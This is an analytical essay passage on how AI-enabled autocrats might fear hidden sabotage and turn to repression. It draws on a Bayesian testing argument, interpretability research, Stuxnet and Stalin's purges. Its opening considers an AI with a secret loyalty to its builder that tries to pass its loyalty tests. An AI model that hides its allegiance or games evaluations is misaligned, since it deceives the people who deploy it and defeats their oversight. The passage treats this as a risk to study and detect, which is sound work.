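Testing may not reassure a ruler, because an AI with a hidden loyalty would try to pass the tests. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that his AI secretly serves its builder. A pass lowers that chance only to about 9% if the tests catch 10% of disloyal systems, but to about 0.1% if they catch 99%.

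Researchers are working on better tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. The tool helped AI investigators work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately given bad aims. The need for such tools is growing. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, people who read only what a model writes may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

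Hidden sabotage has already led one government to suspect its own staff. The United States and Israel used a computer worm, later known as Stuxnet, to wreck centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant while the control room's instruments showed normal readings. David Sanger reported in *The New York Times* in 2012 that Iranian managers shut down whole groups of machines to look for sabotage. American officials told him that the Iranians had also dismissed people over the failures. A ruler whose life depended on machines that could be secretly sabotaged might punish his staff much more harshly.

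A ruler could not easily kill all the engineers who maintain his AI, because he would need them. Stalin faced a similar problem with aircraft designers. His police arrested Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and Sergei Korolev in 1938, and later put both men to work designing aircraft in a prison. A ruler could avoid depending on engineers by letting the AI maintain itself, but then no human expert could warn him if its aims began to change.

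A ruler who feared only the people with access to his AI might put a few hundred engineers in great danger and leave everyone else in peace. But suspicion can spread from a small group to a large one. On Whitewood's account, Stalin's fear of spies among his generals helped lead within weeks to the mass shooting of former peasants. A ruler who believed that foreign agents had reached his engineers might likewise start to suspect anyone with relatives abroad.

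### Before power is secure

A ruler would probably have the most to fear while he was still replacing people with machines. His generals would still have troops, and they would have a reason to strike before they lost their power. His engineers would already have access to the new systems.

Foreign governments might have the same reason to act early. Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought think that very rapid progress in AI could give one country extreme dominance over all the others. They also note that other states could stop a ruler who controls only one state from making his rule permanent. A rival government that expects to be helpless in five years may prefer to attack or sabotage his AI now. The ruler can foresee this, so he has reason to fear war even if nobody has threatened him. Earlier war scares led governments to turn on minorities and critics they saw as a fifth column.

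Suppose a ruler has a 10% chance of losing power in each year of the transition. His chance of keeping power throughout is about 35% if the transition takes ten years and 81% if it takes two. He therefore has good reason to hurry, but hurrying leaves less time to check the new systems for hidden loyalties.

He could also use preventive repression, arresting everyone who might act against him. If that cut the yearly risk to 5%, his chance of surviving a ten-year transition would rise from 35% to 60%. He might think this justified a great many arrests if he expected to rule for life or longer once the machines were in place. But fear might also make him more careful about whom he arrests, since arresting powerful generals could provoke the coup he wants to prevent. People with no troops or powerful friends would then be in the greatest danger.

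If a ruler's position were settled, so that he needed no human supporters and no foreign state could reach him, he would lose nothing by ignoring the names on his watch list. The main remaining danger would be that the AI might be secretly loyal to someone else, and arresting members of the public would not remove that danger.

But he might not realise that the danger from the public had passed. If the number of real threats among a million people fell from ten to zero, a system that was 99% accurate would still flag about 10,000 people, so the list would look almost the same as before. An honest AI could tell him that every name on it was a false alarm, but he would have to trust it enough to leave those people alone.
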